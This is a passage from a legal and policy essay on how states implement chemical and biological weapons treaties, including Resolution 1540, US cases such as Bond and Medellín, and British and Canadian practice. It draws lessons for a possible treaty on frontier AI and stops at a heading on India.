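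The first of these figures makes the laws look stronger than they are. Many of the licensing rules that Drobysz and Walsh found were in health or environmental statutes, or in laws on genetically modified organisms. These rules cover only some of the relevant materials and often have nothing to do with weapons. A customs officer applying them might stop an undeclared shipment of infected tissue but let a fermenter through. The figure for export and import permits in the 2012 survey may be high for the same reason.

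### A binding order to legislate

On 28 April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to pass laws against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons to non-state actors, such as terrorist groups and smugglers. The UN Charter obliges all members to carry out the Council's decisions, so the resolution bound them without signature or ratification, including those that had never joined the Biological Weapons Convention.

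The resolution is more specific than Article IV about what the laws must contain. Under paragraph 2, as UNODA summarises it, each state must adopt and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, acquiring, possessing, developing, transporting, transferring or using these weapons. The laws must also cover attempts, accomplices and financing. Paragraph 3 adds controls on materials. Its export controls, which Drobysz and Walsh describe, must carry criminal or civil penalties and cover even goods that only pass through a country. Each state decides how to write these requirements into national law. A Security Council committee tracks what states have done and publishes periodic reviews.

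Several governments, including India and Pakistan, objected that the Security Council was acting as a legislature. The Council normally responds to a particular crisis with measures that end when the crisis does. In Resolution 1540, fifteen states, five of them with a veto, wrote general rules of unlimited duration for everyone else. States ordinarily take on such duties by negotiating a treaty and then deciding, often through parliament, whether to join it, but the resolution bypassed both steps. The countries with the largest weapons stocks also drafted these rules on others' access to weapons.

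Supporters replied that states had already given their consent when they joined the UN and accepted the Council's powers. A new treaty would have taken years, and the countries most useful to smugglers could have refused to join. The resolution also let each parliament choose the form of its law. The Council, which then included Pakistan, adopted it unanimously. This reply is fairly convincing on whether the order was lawful, but it doesn't really answer the complaint about who wrote it. A parliament that had no part in writing a rule may be slow to enact it.

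De Vries (2023), in *Recent Developments in the National Implementation of Biological Weapons Convention*, assessed states' legislation and found a clear increase in penal laws over the 18 years following the resolution. This doesn't establish that the resolution caused the increase, because it bound every state at once and so left no comparison group. Many governments were rewriting their terrorism laws anyway after the attacks of September 2001, and the OPCW was also pressing them for chemical weapons legislation under its 2003 action plan.

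De Vries also found that some of the laws ban biological weapons in general, while others deal with them specifically as a matter of terrorism. This makes it more likely that Resolution 1540 had some influence, because the terrorism laws look more like a response to it than to Article IV, which doesn't mention terrorists. These laws may also satisfy the resolution while leaving part of the Convention's ban without a penalty.

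Even so, Resolution 1540 did not produce laws quickly. VERTIC's 2012 survey came more than eight years after it. Drobysz and Walsh report that the committee's 2022 review found 38% of all measures implemented in Africa, up from 30% in 2016. These figures also cover nuclear and chemical weapons. Worldwide, the review recorded about 5% fewer border and export control measures for biological materials than for nuclear and chemical ones. The Council had removed the delay between signature and ratification, but bills still had to pass through the same ministries and parliaments.

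The Security Council could in principle order states to regulate frontier AI developers in the same way, but any of its five permanent members could veto the order. Those members include the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are based. Resolution 1540 passed partly because it restrained groups that no permanent member wanted to protect.

### What the laws are for

On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. Pearson and Sims cite the attack as a reason for states to make it a crime to develop, produce or acquire such weapons. Japan could already punish murder, but until April 1995 it had no law against producing sarin, so the police had weaker grounds for moving against the cult's chemical plant before the sarin was used. Japan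 had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention two years earlier but had not yet ratified it.

The case supports biological weapons laws less clearly. Aum had also tried to make weapons from anthrax and botulinum toxin, and Japan already had a statute against biological weapons. In its 1992 submission to the UN, Japan reported legislation on everything the new form covered except imports. The cult went ahead regardless, and the authorities seem to have learned of this work only after the sarin attack. A prohibition gives police and prosecutors the power to act early, but they can use it only if someone detects the work.

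*National Enforcement of Proliferation and Disarmament Law*, an online course unit, describes a German case in which the authorities discovered a planned biological attack in time. Germany joined the Convention in 1983 and amended its War Weapons Act in 1989 to criminalise activities with biological weapons. In February 2019 federal prosecutors charged a couple over a plan to spread ricin, a poison from castor beans, in a terrorist attack. They accused the man of producing a biological weapon under the War Weapons Act and of preparing a serious violent offence under the general criminal code. The Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf sentenced him to ten years in prison on 26 March 2020, and the Federal Court of Justice rejected his appeal that December. His wife received eight years in a separate judgment.

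Nobody had been poisoned, so a homicide law alone would have been an awkward basis for the case. The prosecutors had a specific offence of production, which applied as soon as the man had made the toxin. They also had the charge of preparing an attack, and it is hard to say how much shorter the sentence would have been on that charge alone.

Some biological weapons cases don't involve terrorism. In November 2014 a British court sentenced a graphic designer from London to three years in prison for buying abrin, a plant toxin. The court found that she had meant to poison her mother or, failing that, to kill herself. It was the first conviction under Britain's Biological Weapons Act of 1974. The act bans acquiring a toxin without a peaceful purpose, so prosecutors didn't have to show a political motive. A state whose only law on biological weapons dealt with terrorism would have had to charge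 her with something else.

Few people try to obtain such toxins, and nobody can count those whom the law deterred, so one conviction in forty years does not show that the act was hardly needed. VERTIC now collects prosecutions and administrative proceedings of this kind in its *Chemical, Biological, Radiological and Nuclear (CBRN) Cases Tracker Database*. Each entry sets out the facts, the material, the national law applied and the outcome, so a prosecutor can see how another country used a similar offence. VERTIC compiles the entries from public sources and voluntary submissions. An entry can show that a law works in court, but a country with no entries may have had no offenders, no investigators or no publicity.

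### The Working Group

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, with national implementation as one of its seven topics. Its mandate allows it to propose legally binding measures, but it decides by consensus, so a single government can block its report.

The BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), dated 1 October, says little about national legislation. Its main annex contains 52 paragraphs of recommendations. Five concern national implementation, and only one of these mentions legislation. It says that states "should be encouraged to strengthen, review, and update" their laws on sensitive materials, technologies and disease surveillance, but it sets no deadline and doesn't list what a law should contain. The other four cover matters such as national contact points, awareness-raising and support for states that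 ask for it.

Other parts of the draft might do more for national law. Under one paragraph, the treaty's support unit would compile facts from the parties' annual reports so that states could identify trends and gaps in national implementation. This is the closest the draft comes to an official count, though it would depend on reports that many states don't submit. The unit had four posts, one of them temporary, and the draft would raise the total to seven. The draft would also create a group to work out verification measures, including mandatory declarations and possibly a permanent organisation. If states had to make declarations, most would need laws requiring laboratories to supply the information.

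Progress on the text has been slow. The group failed to finish its report in December 2025 and held an extra session in February 2026. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) recorded agreement at that session on one national implementation paragraph, about education and awareness. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports the support unit's calculation that, by the end of the August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the whole text in formal or informal talks. But agreement on each paragraph is provisional until states accept the entire report, and in August some delegations declined to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted informally. Delegations were still divided over trade restrictions and over whether later bodies must also decide by consensus, and the United States had raised questions about the words "legally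 binding".

The tenth session, the last before the mandate expires, opened in Geneva on 7 December 2026 with five days to settle the rest. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told delegates in a video message that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance and that AI is making biological weapons easier to develop, as The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports. If the delegates reach consensus, their report will go to the Tenth Review Conference in 2027 for a decision. Under the October 2025 draft, the new group on verification would then report to the Eleventh, due in 2032, 31 years after the protocol talks collapsed.

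## The United States and the limits of its treaty power

The United States signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in January 1993. Congress passed the implementing law in October 1998, and the American chemical industry first reported to the OPCW in the spring of 2000. Most frontier AI developers are American, so an AI treaty would achieve little unless it could get through the same process and survive challenges in American courts.

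### From Senate consent to the first inspection

The president can ratify a treaty only if two-thirds of the Senate consents. President Clinton submitted the Convention in November 1993, and committees held 13 hearings on it, according to a briefing for Congress, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002). Supporters arranged a vote for September 1996 but postponed it because they were not sure of winning. The treaty was due to enter into force on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States, and the deadline seems to have helped. On 24 April the Senate consented by 74 votes to 26, with 28 conditions.

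The treaty now bound the United States, but the government still could not make a chemical company declare its plants or admit inspectors. The Senate unanimously passed a bill to grant this power in May 1997. The House then attached the text to a bill on missile sanctions and Iran, which Clinton vetoed in June 1998 because of the sanctions. In October, 17 months after the Senate vote, Congress put the same text into a spending law of more than 900 pages, where it became the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998.

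The regulations took another 14 months. In June 1999 Clinton designated the State Department as the National Authority. The Commerce Department proposed its rules for industry that July, in the Federal Register's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* (1999), and issued the final version on 30 December. According to BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that administers these rules, the first industry declarations went to the OPCW in March 2000, and inspectors completed their first visit to an American industrial site in May.

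Until then the United States was breaking the treaty. Leklem (1998), in *CWC Implementing Legislation Passed by Senate; Future Uncertain*, described more than a year of "technical non-compliance" and blamed delays in the Senate. *Chemical and biological weapon*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, says the breach ended in April 2000, when the industry declaration arrived. The OPCW therefore could not inspect American commercial plants for three years, though it could inspect plants in other member states. A similar delay under an AI treaty would leave several generations of models outside the rules.

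### What the implementing act took back

The 1998 act makes it a federal crime to develop, possess or use a chemical weapon, and it sets up the reports and inspections that the treaty requires. But it also lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it bars sending any sample that inspectors collect in the United States to a laboratory abroad. Congress also exempted some chemicals from reporting and routine inspection, including any mixture with less than 10% of a Schedule 2 chemical.

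Bowman reports critics' argument that the Convention has no clause letting a party refuse an inspection, so a president who used this power could put the country in breach. Other governments might also copy the exemption, even if no president ever used it. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2003) adds that keeping all analysis inside the United States undermines confidence in the results. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*, inspectors bring their own equipment and would rarely need an outside laboratory. When they did, its analysis could settle whether a country had cheated.

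Supporters of the restrictions feared industrial espionage. The Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) quotes senators who warned that a skilled chemical engineer could learn a lot about a business from a single routine inspection. Senator Orrin Hatch defended the bill, saying it fully implemented the treaty while protecting Americans' constitutional rights.

The power to refuse an inspection probably does not breach the treaty until a president uses it. The ban on exporting samples is harder to defend because it leaves officials no choice. If OPCW inspectors asked to send a sample to a laboratory in Europe, American law would require officials to refuse, and a state cannot use its own law to excuse a breach. That rule is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States has never ratified the convention, but its courts and executive branch generally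 treat it as a statement of customary international law (Mulligan, 2023, *International Law and Agreements*).

The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids reservations to its articles, so the United States could not openly exempt itself from inspections when it joined. The US implementing act partly did so through national law. Congress would probably want similar clauses in a law implementing an AI treaty, one to keep inspectors out of data centres that do military work and another to keep copies of a model inside the country. Other governments could then ask for the same limits.

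### Bond v. United States and Missouri v. Holland

Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, discovered that her husband had made another woman pregnant. Bond repeatedly put toxic chemicals on the woman's mailbox, front door knob and car door handles. The only injury was a minor burn on the woman's thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the 1998 act with possessing and using a chemical weapon. She pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and the court sentenced her to six years in prison.

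The charge fitted the words of the act, which defines a toxic chemical as one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to people or animals, and exempts only peaceful purposes and a few other uses. This is close to the treaty's own broad definition, but it covers many household products if someone uses them to hurt a neighbour. The federal appeals court called the decision to prosecute puzzling but upheld the conviction.

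Bond also argued that Congress had no power to punish her. The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves most criminal law to the states. Prosecutors often defend federal crimes as regulation of interstate commerce, but here they had disavowed that argument in the trial court. They relied instead on the treaty, and therefore on *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 Supreme Court decision about migratory birds.

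In 1914 and 1915, two federal courts ruled that Congress could not protect migratory birds, because the states controlled the wildlife within their borders. The United States then made a treaty with Britain to protect birds that crossed the Canadian border, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to implement it. Missouri sued to stop enforcement of the law and lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, there could be "no dispute about the validity of the statute" that carried it out. On this reading, a treaty can let Congress regulate something it otherwise could not.

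On 2 June 2014 all nine justices voted to overturn Bond's conviction. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question and did not reconsider *Holland*. He held that courts need a clear indication from Congress before they read a federal law to cover purely local crimes. He found none in an act that implements a treaty about chemical warfare and terrorism. The federal government could still use the act against assassins, terrorists and people whose actions might cause mass suffering.

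The other three justices thought that the act plainly covered Bond and that Congress had exceeded its powers. Justice Antonin Scalia, joined on this point by Clarence Thomas, argued that the power to make treaties does not include the power to implement them, for which Congress would have to use one of its other powers. Thomas, joined by Scalia and Samuel Alito, would also have limited treaties themselves to dealings with other nations, excluding purely domestic affairs. Alito added that if the Convention required the United States to criminalise conduct like Bond's, it went beyond the treaty power.

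Under Scalia's limit, the president and Senate could validly bind the country to a treaty that Congress had no power to carry out. Thomas's limit would avoid some of these cases by ruling out the treaty itself, but judges would then have to decide which subjects are international enough. That is hard to decide for AI because a model trained in one state can be in use worldwide on the day of its release.

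Scholars disagree about *Holland* too. Nicholas Quinn Rosenkranz, a law professor, argued in 2005 that the Court should overturn it because a treaty should not enlarge Congress's powers. He found the majority's reading of the statute in *Bond* relatively uninteresting, but thought the concurring justices' constitutional argument extremely important. Meyer, in *Trick or Treaty Power*, criticised Scalia's opinion for what it ignored. Dodge (2014), in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties*, would let the president and Congress decide what belongs in a treaty. He points out that the Senate already takes care not to accept obligations that intrude on the states, and that Congress can implement most treaties under its other powers, including its power over commerce.

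Dodge also thinks the ruling did not harm American compliance, because the Convention does not require prosecutions to be federal. He seems right about Bond, whom Pennsylvania could have prosecuted for assault. Scalia's practical objection is stronger. SCOTUSblog reports that he accused the majority of performing "gruesome surgery" on the act and doubted that anyone could still use it to prosecute treaty violations. He was probably exaggerating, since Roberts expressly left serious crimes within the act, but the ruling does leave the act's outer limits unclear.

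*Holland* is still the law, although Mulligan cites a federal appeals court that wrote in 2022 that it "might rest on shaky ground". *Bond* matters more immediately to anyone drafting an AI statute, because a court may interpret a broad definition narrowly if it also covers a student's homework program. A broad definition does keep up with the technology, while a compute threshold is much clearer but Congress or an agency has to keep revising it.

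### Medellín v. Texas

José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for murder. Nobody had told him after his arrest that he could ask the Mexican consulate for help, although the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires this. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice, which held in 2004 that Medellín and 50 other Mexicans were entitled to have their convictions and sentences reviewed, even if they had raised the point too late under state rules. In February 2005 President George W. Bush announced in a memorandum that the United States would comply by having state courts give effect to the judgment, but a Texas court refused to do so.

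Medellín appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court and lost by six votes to three. In *Medellin v. Texas* (2008), the Court accepted that the International Court's judgment bound the United States under international law but held that it was not law in American courts. Under the UN Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with the International Court's decisions. The majority read this as a promise of future action by the political branches rather than an instruction to judges. If a state doesn't comply, the Charter's remedy is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

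The president's memorandum did not make the obligation enforceable either. A president's authority has to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and the U.S. Supreme Court found no basis for the memorandum in either. If the Senate consented to a treaty on the understanding that it would have no effect of its own in American courts, the president cannot rely on that treaty to give it such an effect. The Court called the president's reasons for wanting to comply "plainly compelling" but held that only Congress could turn the obligation into domestic law. Congress did not do so, and Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

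If the Senate consented to an AI treaty that required safety tests before release, but Congress never passed an implementing act, the president could not order a developer to run the tests just by citing the treaty. The president also could not force Congress to legislate. In 1796 Alexander Hamilton argued that the House of Representatives had to vote the money for a treaty with Britain, while James Madison thought the House was free to decide. Mulligan notes that no court has settled the question.

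Scholars still argue over how many treaties American judges should apply directly. *Executing Foster v. Neilson* (Sloss, 2012) divides them into nationalists, who prefer a limited role for judges and usually want Congress to act first, and transnationalists, who generally want courts to do more. Their dispute matters much less for AI safety than for a prisoner who claims a right under a treaty, because new crimes and public spending need an act of Congress either way.

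### Treaties and executive agreements

American lawyers use "treaty" more narrowly than international lawyers do, to mean an agreement that has the Senate's consent. The president can also bind the country internationally through an executive agreement, and commentators estimate that more than 90% of American international agreements take this form. The table below draws on Mulligan.

| | Senate treaty | Congressional-executive agreement | Sole executive agreement |
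|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves it | President and two-thirds of the Senate | President and a majority of both houses, by ordinary law | President alone |
| Force in American courts, if self-executing | Equal to a federal statute | Equal to a federal statute | Above state law, but usually below a federal statute on matters within Congress's powers |
| How it ends | Presidents have withdrawn alone, though some scholars dispute their power to do so | Presidents claim the power to withdraw alone unless Congress has restricted it | President alone |

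The president can also make some executive agreements under an earlier treaty, for example about the staff of an American base abroad. If a later federal statute conflicts with any of these agreements, American courts apply the statute, except perhaps where the president has exclusive authority. The United States remains bound by the agreement under international law.

A congressional-executive agreement does not need the votes of 67 senators, and trade deals such as the North American Free Trade Agreement have used this route. It is unclear whether an AI agreement could. Some scholars treat the route as a full alternative to a Senate treaty. Others, including Laurence Tribe, say important agreements need the Senate's consent. John Yoo argues that Congress can approve agreements on commerce, but that arms control requires a treaty. An agreement on testing commercial models would qualify more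 easily under Yoo's view than one limiting military AI.

Arms control faces a further hurdle because a federal law generally bars the government from agreeing to limit American forces or armaments in a "militarily significant" way except by treaty or act of Congress. In 1972 Congress used an ordinary law to approve an interim nuclear arms agreement with the Soviet Union. But when the Senate consented to the Chemical Weapons Convention, it declared that it would consider future agreements of this kind only as treaties.

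Presidents have also joined agreements without a new vote in Congress by arguing that existing law already let them carry out the terms. The Obama administration did this for the Paris Agreement on climate change. President Trump withdrew from it, President Biden rejoined, and President Trump gave notice of withdrawal again in January 2025. A comment published by the American Society of International Law assumes that joining the Council of Europe's AI convention, which the United States signed in 2024, would require a vote in Congress. A vote is the more likely course, but a president might follow the Paris precedent and try to join without one.

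Leaving a treaty does not repeal the statute that implements it. If a president withdrew from an AI treaty, developers would still have to obey the statute until Congress repealed it or it expired. The statute would be safest if Congress had based it on the commerce power. A statute that depended on *Holland* alone might lose its constitutional basis along with the treaty.

### Duties that Congress could put on AI developers

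Congress can regulate frontier developers without a treaty, through its power over interstate and foreign commerce, because they sell access to their models across state lines and abroad and buy chips in an international market. Even Scalia accepted in *Bond* that Congress could implement treaties through its other powers, which he called "quite robust". The argument over *Holland* would matter more if a law covered a hobbyist who ran a downloaded model at home. Even then the commerce power might be enough, since the Supreme Court relied on it in 2005 to uphold a federal ban on marijuana that patients grew for their own use.

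The table gives likely answers for several duties. Courts have ruled on very few laws of this kind, so the answers are estimates.

| Duty | Within the commerce power? | Main constitutional objection |
|---|---|---|
| Get a licence for training runs above a compute threshold | Almost certainly | Few, if the rules are clear |
| Test a model before selling access to it | Almost certainly | Free speech, if a court treats the model's release as publication |
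| Report test results and accidents to an agency | Almost certainly | Compelled speech and loss of trade secrets, both fairly weak if the agency keeps the reports confidential |
| Publish the company's own assessment of the risks | Almost certainly | Compelled speech |
| Keep a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, unpublished | Almost certainly | Free speech |
| Admit inspectors to a data centre | Almost certainly | Search and seizure, and loss of trade secrets |
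| Make state agencies carry out the inspections | No | Congress may not order states to run a federal programme |

California and New York have already imposed some of these duties under their own laws.

A treaty would not remove the free-speech objections. In *Boos v. Barry* (1988), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on signs criticising a foreign government near its embassy in Washington. The government had defended the ban partly by citing its international duty to protect the dignity of embassies. The Court answered that no agreement with another country can free Congress from the Constitution's limits.

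Restricting the publication of model weights raises the hardest speech question. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Developers could argue that they use weights the same way. The government could respond that people can't read billions of numbers as they read source code, and that it is regulating what the file does. Neither argument is certain to win. The closest precedent against requiring companies to publish risk assessments is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which another appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled hate speech and disinformation. A requirement to report measured test results would be easier to defend than a requirement to give an opinion on a disputed risk.

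Inspections raise a different problem, because the Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. The 1998 chemical weapons act therefore requires a warrant whenever the owner refuses consent. A routine inspection requires only an administrative warrant, which a judge must issue if the visit meets the act's conditions. A challenge inspection, which another country can demand if it suspects cheating, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause, and a foreign government's suspicion may not be enough for that. An American judge could then block an inspection that the treaty required, even if the president wanted it to go ahead.

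An AI law could copy the administrative warrant fairly easily, because it could list the data centres it covers and limit the number of visits. Copying the 1998 act's protection for trade secrets might be more expensive. The act lets a company sue the United States for confidential information lost through an inspection, and once the company makes a plausible case, the government has to disprove it. Bowman reports that critics feared this would encourage unfounded claims. If a leading model's weights leaked after an inspection, even a justified claim could run to billions of dollars.

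### What a president could do by order

An executive order can direct federal agencies, but it can bind a private company only if a statute or the Constitution gives the president that power. The president could tell agencies to buy only models that had passed certain tests, subject to procurement law, or tell the Commerce Department to use its existing powers over exports of AI chips. Companies can also agree to do more, as they did in the White House accord of September 2026. A general requirement to get a licence before training a model would almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

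In October 2023, President Biden tried to stretch the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to cover AI. His executive order used it to require companies to report training runs of more than 10^26 operations, along with the results of their safety tests. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, before the department had issued a final rule.

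## Britain, Canada, India and Nigeria, where treaties need an act of parliament

Courts in Britain, Canada, India and Nigeria generally cannot apply a treaty without a statute, even a self-executing one, which American courts can apply directly. They may, however, use a treaty to interpret an unclear law. Canada, India and Nigeria took this rule from Britain, but the four countries have had quite different problems with it.

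### The Tin Council and Miller cases

English courts cannot enforce rights under a treaty unless Parliament has put them into a statute. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this rule in *J. H. Rayner v Department of Trade and Industry* (1990), where Lord Oliver wrote that treaties "are not self-executing". The case concerned the International Tin Council, an intergovernmental body in London that traded tin to steady its price. The Council ran out of money in October 1985, owing banks and metal dealers hundreds of millions of pounds. Its creditors sued the member states, including Britain, arguing among other things that the treaty behind the Council made its members liable for its debts. The Lords rejected the claim because the Council was a separate legal person in English law and had made its own contracts. Even if the treaty gave the creditors further rights, an English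 court could not enforce them, because Parliament had not enacted them.

In Britain, a treaty needs an act of parliament to change domestic law because ministers make treaties under the royal prerogative, the powers that the Crown holds without a statute. If treaties changed the law by themselves, ministers could legislate without Parliament by signing one.

In *Miller* (2017), the Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to leaving a treaty. It held by eight votes to three that ministers could not begin Britain's withdrawal from the European Union without an act of Parliament, because withdrawal would remove rights people held under a British statute. Ministers can usually leave other treaties on their own, but the implementing statute stays in force, as it does in the United States.

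Parliament can also delay ratification. Under the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010, the government must normally lay a treaty before both houses for 21 sitting days. If the House of Commons votes against ratification in that time, a minister can explain why the treaty should go ahead, which starts another 21 sitting days. The Commons can then vote against it again, so in theory it could block a treaty indefinitely. But the act doesn't guarantee a debate or a vote, the government controls most of the Commons' timetable, and the Commons never used this power in the act's first fifteen years. The act also covers only treaties, so ministers can endorse a summit declaration on AI without showing it to Parliament.

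The need for a statute gives Parliament more influence than the 21 days do. British governments normally ratify a treaty only after the law it requires is in place. For example, Parliament passed the Biological Weapons Act in February 1974, and Britain ratified the convention in March 1975.

### The Chemical Weapons Act 1996

Britain followed the same order for chemical weapons. Parliament passed the Chemical Weapons Act in April 1996, the government ratified the Convention in May, and the treaty entered into force a year later.

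The act makes it a crime to use, develop, produce, possess or transfer a chemical weapon, with a maximum sentence of life in prison. It applies abroad to British nationals and, although the treaty does not require this, to companies incorporated in Britain. It also requires firms and universities to report work with certain chemicals and to admit inspectors, and it requires a licence for the most dangerous substances.

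The act requires the government to report to Parliament every year on how the law is working. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the National Authority collects information from about 350 organisations a year. In 2025 it licensed 11 organisations to produce, possess or use Schedule 1 chemicals for medicine or research, but only two of them were allowed to produce the chemicals. Britain sent all its declarations to the OPCW on time. Firms must report Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals in any quantity, though for small amounts Britain passes on only national totals.

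The OPCW carried out five inspections in Britain in 2025, half as many as the year before. Three were at plants making chemicals outside the schedules, and at one of these the inspectors took and analysed samples. The other two were at Porton Down, the government's defence laboratory. All five ended with no unresolved issues. Since 1997 the OPCW has made 227 inspections in the country, while the number of sites declared as large-scale producers of unscheduled chemicals has fallen from 132 to 66.

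These figures show that the act works on organisations that cooperate, but there is much less evidence about people who hide what they are doing. In 2015 a court sentenced Mohammed Ammer Ali, from Liverpool, to eight years in prison under the act for trying to buy ricin online from an undercover American agent, who sent him harmless powder instead. In 2018 prosecutors charged two Russian suspects in the Salisbury poisoning with offences that included using and possessing Novichok, which the act's general definition of a chemical weapon covered. The suspects were in Russia, which does not extradite its citizens, so the charges have not led to a trial.

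### The AI bill promised in 2024

In July 2024 Keir Starmer's new Labour government promised a law on frontier AI in the King's Speech, the list of bills that the monarch reads out at the start of a parliamentary session. *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*, by Edwards and Bond, quotes the pledge to "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models. No such bill followed, and the next King's Speech, in May 2026, did not mention one. According to DLA Piper's *UK the King's Speech 2026 cybersecurity at the forefront* (2026), the government had decided to put its AI measures into bills on other subjects.

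For most of 2026 ministers neither revived the promise nor dropped it. Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, told a parliamentary committee in a September letter that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that in October he promised to "legislate wherever necessary".

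Britain has no frontier AI law and no bill for one. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI and said independent testing before release should not become a legal duty, according to Constantin (2026), *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*. A few days earlier the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, had called for such testing to become the norm.

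Reynolds mainly argues that Britain could lose access to the best models, which American companies make, if it passes a law. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, relies on developers' cooperation, and officials worry that a new regulator might make developers less willing to share models early. But access is already uncertain without a law. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a statement to Parliament in October, Narayan (2026) described weeks of work with the companies and the US government "to retain access" to models before release.

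The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same dependence. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, disclosure of accidents, or action by a company when the institute considers a model more dangerous than the company does. It found ten gaps in British rules, including no power to demand access, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee accepts that most developers are based in the United States and China, beyond British jurisdiction, but its chairman, Liam Byrne, says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

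There is a little evidence on how a frontier AI law might affect Britain's access to AI models. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of model releases were late or missing in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Britain has no frontier AI law that could explain its delays, while the EU has had its AI Act since 2024. The difference of four percentage points suggests that Britain would lose some access, but not most of it, under a law like the EU's. A stricter law might reduce access further, and the figures combine short delays with outright refusals.

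The government may still get some powers over developers through its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which sets security rules for essential services such as hospitals, energy and water. In October it proposed a new clause that, in Smith's reading, would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the clause as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and may be reading it as broadly as possible. Even on that reading, ministers could order tests of models on which essential services depend, but developers would have no general duty to test before release. The bill had not yet become law at the end of November.

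Meanwhile the government is seeking an international agreement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, sets out Andy Burnham's plan for a "Manchester Compact" among the countries of the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027. The compact would include independent checks on developers and prompt reporting of incidents. Britain usually passes a law before ratifying a treaty, so if the compact were a treaty, ministers would need the kind of bill that Reynolds rejects. They would not have to introduce one for a political commitment.

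### Canada and the Labour Conventions case

Canada's federal parliament can pass a law to implement a treaty only if it could have passed the same law without the treaty. The rule comes from a dispute over three laws that the federal parliament passed in 1935, on weekly rest, minimum wages and hours of work, to carry out conventions of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The next government doubted that the laws were valid and asked the courts to decide.

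In January 1937 the Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London, then Canada's final court of appeal, struck down all three federal labour laws. In the *Labour Conventions* case it held that working conditions fell under "property and civil rights", which the constitution leaves to the provinces, and that signing a convention did not give the federal parliament power over them. Lord Atkin wrote that there was "no such thing as treaty legislation as such". The US Supreme Court had decided the opposite 17 years earlier in *Missouri v. Holland*.

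The federal government can still ratify a treaty on a provincial subject, but Canada will be in breach if a province then refuses to legislate. The government therefore usually consults the provinces first, which can take a long time. Canada did not ratify the ILO's 1973 convention on the minimum working age until 2016, partly because provincial laws had to comply.

Canada's federal parliament could probably enact the core of an AI safety treaty. Its power over criminal law lets it ban and punish dangerous activities, and it passed a chemical weapons act in 1995. It can also regulate trade between provinces and with other countries, and legislate on matters of national concern that provinces cannot handle separately. The Supreme Court of Canada relied on this last power in 1988 to uphold a ban on dumping waste at sea, which implemented a treaty, and in 2021 to uphold a minimum national carbon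 price. A licence for the largest training runs would have a fair chance of being upheld on the same ground, since one province that refused to require it could attract the developers that the others were trying to control.

Rules on how people use AI are more likely to be provincial. Provinces control most of the law on contracts, compensation for injuries, employment and the professions. If a treaty required compensation for anyone harmed by an AI system, all ten provinces might have to change their laws. Quebec already requires businesses to tell people when a decision about them was fully automated, and Ontario has passed a law on AI in its public sector.

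Canada's one attempt at a general AI law reflected the division of powers by keeping to subjects that the federal parliament controls. The government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. Its main duties covered only AI activities in international or interprovincial trade. A separate part created crimes, such as knowingly making available a system likely to cause serious harm.

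The bill died in January 2025, when the prime minister, Justin Trudeau, ended the parliamentary session while a committee was still studying the bill. Critics had complained that the government drafted it with little consultation and left the key term, "high-impact system", to be defined in regulations. The government had also tied it to a contested reform of privacy law. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for AI that May, said he would not bring the bill back in the same form. The constitution affected how the government wrote the bill but doesn't seem to have stopped it.

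### India's power to legislate and its delay

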